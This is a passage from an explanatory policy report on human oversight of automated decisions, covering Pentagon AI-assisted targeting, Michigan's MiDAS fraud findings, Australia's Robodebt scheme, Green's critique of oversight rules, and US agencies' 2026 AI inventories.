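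The Pentagon began building human safeguards of this kind but then abandoned them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. Their judgement covers many operations, so it doesn't prove that the programme would have saved the school.

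### American rules on human judgement

M-25-21's duties for federal agencies don't cover AI in national security systems, so the Pentagon follows its own policy. Its 2023 directive, which Lyngaas quotes, requires weapon designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the quoted phrase doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or require a reviewer to have independent information.

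The phrase also applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Maven proposes targets but isn't itself a weapon, so the directive's wording fits it poorly, even though its output can determine where a weapon goes. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where they may use AI in the steps before a strike.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, the document describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It also describes a future in which AI systems initiate actions and people monitor them. On the ten-level scale, that would be a move from level 5 or below to at least level 6. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

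This passage is in a chapter about the future and doesn't authorise any particular system. The same doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and says commanders remain responsible whatever tool they use. It also says that AI-enhanced decisions need clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The warning about over-reliance is sound, but the Patriot cases suggest that a person who only monitors needs more training and better information than one who initiates action. A plan to give people less time should explain how they will get both.

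In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the update was due in late August or September. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 directive on September 16, but this doesn't show whether the Pentagon had completed an update by then.

On June 25 the Pentagon announced AI tools that would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders around the world. It said the tools would not select or strike targets autonomously. People would still choose among the options, but the stated aim is to turn intelligence into options faster. Whether reviewers benefit depends on how commands use the time saved. For example, a command that spent six hours preparing options and one hour checking them could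 now spend three hours on checks and still finish sooner. It could also keep the one-hour check, or shorten it, and strike more targets.

### Speed, approval and control

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. No public evidence contradicts this for the strikes on Iran. Leaving the decision to a human is an important limit because that person can refuse, and a court or commander can hold them responsible. But a person also decided to fire at the Tornado, acting within the rules but relying on a wrong label. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, raised a better question with Lyngaas when he asked whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output that was part of it.

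Supporters of faster targeting argue that the side that understands the battlefield and acts first has the advantage, which Kurilla calls "decision advantage". Air defence is good evidence that speed can protect people. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriots in 2003 engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Crews could not have engaged the missiles in time if they had debated each launch at length.

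The argument from time pressure is weaker when the target is a building, because the attacker can choose when to strike it, whereas a defender must stop an incoming missile before it hits. Speed may still matter to an attacker. Striking many sites at once may protect aircrews by destroying defences before they can respond, and a mobile launcher may be gone in an hour. Neither justifies skipping checks on fixed targets beforehand, when there is time.

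At a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on September 16, witnesses argued that an approval button doesn't demonstrate human control over AI-assisted targeting. They were right, and the same is true when a caseworker clicks to approve a decision. But this also means that the button is poor evidence of whether commanders in Iran thought before approving targets.

An article in War on the Rocks takes a position between these. It accepts that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at the speeds AI allows, but argues for redesigning oversight rather than giving it up. One proposal is to have a separate AI system challenge each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while people still have time to respond. Like any second checker, this system would need its own data, because the outdated entry for Minab could have misled both systems.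 The article also warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees.

Even with perfect data, people would still have to make some judgements. According to the article, in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. A lawful attack on an enemy commander might still wreck ceasefire talks, for example. An AI system can flag such consequences, but somebody has to decide how much they matter, and there may not be enough time to do that for a list of a thousand targets.

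The Pentagon could test human control in exercises, which would give better evidence than an approval record. It could mix schools and clinics that have outdated military labels in with the valid targets, much as the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to face surprises. Repeating the exercise at different speeds would show how fast reviewers can work before they start to miss the mislabelled sites.

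### What secrecy keeps unknown

As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not released its report on Minab. Sources told Bloomberg that officials intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, though they had not made a final decision. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and a Senate draft also sought its release. Without the report, outsiders can't tell what "over-reliance" on AI meant or which check would have caught the old data.

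The April doctrine isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't published it, and the latest public version dates from 2018. There are also no public figures for how many of Maven's proposals people rejected in Iran, how long they took to review each one, or how many of the approved targets turned out to be wrong. Some of this information could help an enemy, but publishing the total number of rejected proposals a year later seems unlikely to.

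In some cases the military itself may not know whether AI was used in a strike. After American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped identify the targets, according to Airwars. But when asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, the Pentagon replied that it couldn't determine whether AI had been used (Hehir, 2026, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*). If that reply is accurate, declassifying the files would not show whether it was used, because nobody recorded which targets came from the software.

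## Audits and inquiries into public agencies

A welfare agency keeps files on its claimants, so somebody can review its decisions years later and count the wrong ones. Officials in Michigan did this after an automated system failed, and a public inquiry examined a larger failure in Australia. Both systems followed fixed rules written by people and used no machine learning. The two cases therefore don't show how accurate a modern model would be, but they do show what can happen when an agency cuts back human checks.

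### Michigan: fraud findings with and without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. Michigan Public (2015) reports that MiDAS searched for cases where a claimant's information didn't match the employer's, and could then issue a fraud finding without anyone reviewing it. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015.

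The agency later re-examined the findings from this period that nobody had appealed. These are the final results, from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

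The first figure is lower than the 93 per cent in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which covered only some of the cases.

The figures don't establish that the investigators halved the error rate. Cases were not assigned to them at random, so they may have received the ones with better evidence. The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, which leaves out any claimants whom an investigator cleared. Suppose the computer flags 100 people and is wrong about 85. Investigators who uphold the 15 real frauds and 12 of the false ones have a reversal rate of 44 per cent, although they caught 73 of the 85 errors. Investigators who upheld every flagged case could have the same rate if they started with stronger cases.

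Either way, about 9,900 fraud findings were wrong even though an investigator had been involved. The agency could truthfully have told those claimants that a person had handled their case.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't intended to cheat. MiDAS had correctly detected a mismatch between two records, but fraud depends on intent, and to establish that, an investigator would have had to question the claimant.

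Another fault was in the wage data. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for the cases with staff involvement. The agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72 per cent of the reversals among these cases. With this averaging, someone who lost a job at the end of January would seem to have earned wages in March while claiming benefits. An investigator who relied on the same averages could not have noticed the mistake.

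Few people appealed. Appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 per cent of the total. The agency eventually reversed about 70 per cent of the findings that nobody had appealed, so a low number of appeals doesn't show that an agency's decisions are sound.

### The checks that Robodebt removed

Australia's welfare department had long checked the income people declared against their tax records. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a high likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more exact pay information.

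Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, removed most of this work. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, describes the changes in its final report, excerpted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The department began treating the tax record as proof of income unless the person supplied better evidence. It asked people to explain discrepancies online, sometimes about work they had done five years earlier. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the income total, the system spread it evenly over the period the employer had given and calculated a debt.

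A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaged over the whole year, that income is A$500 a fortnight. If benefits start to shrink once a person earns A$300 a fortnight, the system finds an overpayment in every fortnight of the second half, although the student earned nothing then. A compliance officer who phoned the employer would have found out in minutes that the job had ended.

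The department could have foreseen how often it would use averaging to calculate debts, because only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots made contact. By January 27, 2017, it had done this for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme. It had deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters, and it told its officers to send callers back to the website. So the scheme's staff had mostly stopped checking whether the debts were real.

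The inquiry described the software as a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The US memorandum M-25-21 would not cover a rule-based system like this, but Canada's directive would.

### Why appeals did not stop the scheme

People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was free for social security cases. Its members repeatedly set debts aside because average income can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department then corrected the debt in each case but kept averaging income for everyone else. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records a minister telling Parliament that there had been 424 tribunal cases on averaging.

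The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level if it thought these rulings were wrong, but it didn't. An appeal would have made the cases public, whereas first-level decisions on social security were not published. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the inquiry's finding that the decision not to appeal shielded the government from bad publicity.

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calculates that only one in 2,000 of Robodebt's 794,000 unfounded debts reached the tribunal. People had to go through an internal review first, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation. Carney made five of the rulings that the department ignored, so he is not a neutral observer, but his count rests on a list of cases that the inquiry's staff compiled.

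Other checks failed too. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported in 2017 that the debts raised by the system were accurate based on the available information, and ministers cited this as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 outside lawyers gave the department draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

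Two Federal Court cases ended the practice. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to avoid a judgment. The second led to a declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt, and in November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts on that basis alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

The tribunal's members understood the error and could correct it, but only for the person in front of them. Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new tribunal's leaders can refer a recurring problem to the department responsible, which has three months to report what it has done. Carney considers this a real improvement but points out that nothing guarantees a remedy. A referral still depends on somebody appealing first.

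### Green's argument against relying on oversight

The usual response to such failures is to require a human in the process. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents that do this, including laws, proposed laws, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on risk scores. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

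Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations from the system don't reduce either error. The policies then make the problem worse by making flawed tools seem acceptable. Green sees no reason to allow an algorithm if officials trust it only with a person to correct it and there is no evidence that the person can.

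One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court acknowledged doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change sentences, and in that case it needs stronger safeguards than a warning to the judge.

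The first part of the argument is too sweeping. The clinicians who read knee scans corrected most of the AI's errors, and the call workers in Allegheny County, an exception that Green mentions, noticed many scores that were too low. The second part can hold even if some reviewers do well. A rule that accepts any reviewer treats those clinicians and Michigan's investigators alike, so an agency gains nothing under that rule by checking how good its reviewers are.

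Green would replace such rules with a two-stage process. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works and that staff decide better with the algorithm than without it. The agency would then publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic body had approved it.

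The first stage is practical because an agency can test its staff on old cases with known answers before a system goes live. The test won't show how carefully they work a year later, so the agency would need to repeat it. The second stage is less certain to help. The Australian Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that falsely said the method of assessing income would not change. Publishing the proposal might have exposed the false claim, since the department's own lawyers had already raised doubts about income averaging. But critics would have needed enough detail to recognise the method.

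### Oversight for accountability and appeal

One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Someone accused of fraud needs to be able to give their account to a person who can change the decision, and the public needs to know who is responsible for it. Both matter even if the reviewer makes as many mistakes as the machine. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation of how the process works. It also said agencies should make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and suggested a body with the power to audit such systems.

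The reply is right, but it doesn't justify treating the reviewer as protection against errors. Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although the chief estimated that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives deserved some of the blame, but the chief and the vendors had more control over whether the police used such a system.

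Green doesn't propose abolishing human oversight, so the two positions are compatible. An agency could state what its reviewers are for and then provide evidence of whether they do it. If their job is to catch errors, the agency should measure how many they catch. If it is to hear appeals, the agency should find out what share of the people it has wronged reach them, and whether a successful appeal leads to corrections for others in the same position.

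### How US agencies met the 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave federal agencies until April 3, 2026 to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared some of the answers with the public inventories of AI uses that agencies must keep.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
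|---|---|
| Labor | Said it complied and had paused or ended anything that didn't. It listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the required entries for 90 deployed uses. It retired four others or moved them back to a stage before deployment |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
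| State | Retired one use. Its other two had no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact. Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory and did not answer |

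The last group may have done the work without publishing it, but there was reason to doubt this in at least one case. Earlier in the year, FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* reported that the FBI, part of the Justice Department, had not completed the required steps for any of its deployed high-impact uses.

Agencies that weren't ready could have used a waiver, but FedScoop found that very few did. The Energy Department used one for a document search tool that it didn't class as high-impact. An agency can avoid the paperwork of a waiver by reclassifying a system as not high-impact, because the minimum practices then no longer apply.

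### Labels that vary and change

The share of AI uses labelled high-impact differs enormously between agencies. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* gives these figures for the 2025 inventories:

| Department | Share of AI uses labelled high-impact |
|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Under 1% (two of nearly 450) |
| Homeland Security | 23% |
| Justice | 36% |
| Veterans Affairs | 59% |

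Some of the gap may reflect differences in the agencies' work, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and uses AI to help with colonoscopies and breast examinations. But Health and Human Services also left the label off systems that had carried an equivalent one. In 2024 it listed a tool to process reports about the safety of migrant children released from its care, and said the tool would recommend which reports to handle first. In a very similar entry in the 2025 inventory, the department mentions only extracting data and checking whether forms are complete. The lower label may be right if the tool no longer ranks the reports, but if it still does, it influences how soon somebody looks into a child's safety.

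Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. The department also moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage, where the minimum practices are not fully binding. It gave no reason for the downgrade or the move. It did explain its downgrade of a visa database, and it increased scrutiny of an airport screening tool by raising its label. It also retired the "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond.

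Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises DHS for avoiding the high-risk label by arguing that a person reviews the AI's output. Froude works for an advocacy group that opposes much of the administration's policy, but the objection is consistent with M-25-21, under which human oversight doesn't determine whether a use is high-impact. In October, FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on certain uses.

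### A hiring memo and a staffing problem

The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the government, advised agencies in an August 2026 memo that AI for evaluating job applicants is usually not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The agency argues that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the review supplies "the decision's own justification", so the AI's output is no longer a principal basis for the decision.

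This is a fair description of a careful review. But an agency has to assume the review is careful in order to apply the lower label, and that label then exempts the agency from the testing and monitoring that could show whether the review is careful. Suppose an AI system summarises 500 applications and recommends 20. An official who studies those 20 thoroughly has chosen independently among them, but has not reviewed the decision to leave out the other 480. According to the memo, a high-impact label doesn't prohibit a tool, so agencies have less reason to avoid the label.

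Agencies may also lack the people to carry out such reviews. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October that the government no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal access rights, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of the networks.

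Those conditions suit the computer systems Rojas manages, because they limit the damage an agent can do to a network. They would do little to protect a claimant, since a program with minimal access can still wrongly stop a payment. The remark was one official's opinion, and at the same event an adviser at Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of keeping people involved. But if other agencies are as short of staff, the independent review that the hiring memo describes may often not happen.

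### What self-reported inventories cannot show

An inventory is an agency's own account of itself. It can reveal a missing safeguard, as with NASA's unfinished review, but a completed entry doesn't prove that the safeguard works. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found the required information in Homeland Security's January inventory, though the entries contained little information about how well immigration enforcement tools performed.

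The percentages are also hard to compare because they depend on what each agency counts as one use. A department that lists every office chatbot separately will have a smaller high-impact share than one that groups them, even if both run the same risky systems. Agencies also report some software in little detail. FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* describes a program that can tag documents as relevant on its own. The Department of Homeland Security mentions it only in a combined list of commercial products, which gives no risk level or safeguards.

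The inventory can also be out of date. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used a translation tool in interviews for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. Anyone whose words the tool mistranslated during that year could not have learned of its use from the inventory.

Above all, the entries don't include the number of wrong decisions or the share that reviewers caught. Michigan learned its reversal rates by reopening tens of thousands of cases, but an auditor could get a useful estimate from far fewer. If the true reversal rate were 44 per cent, a random sample of 400 findings would usually give an estimate within five percentage points of it. The auditor should come from outside the agency and should also sample the cases that reviewers dismissed, which Michigan's figures left out.
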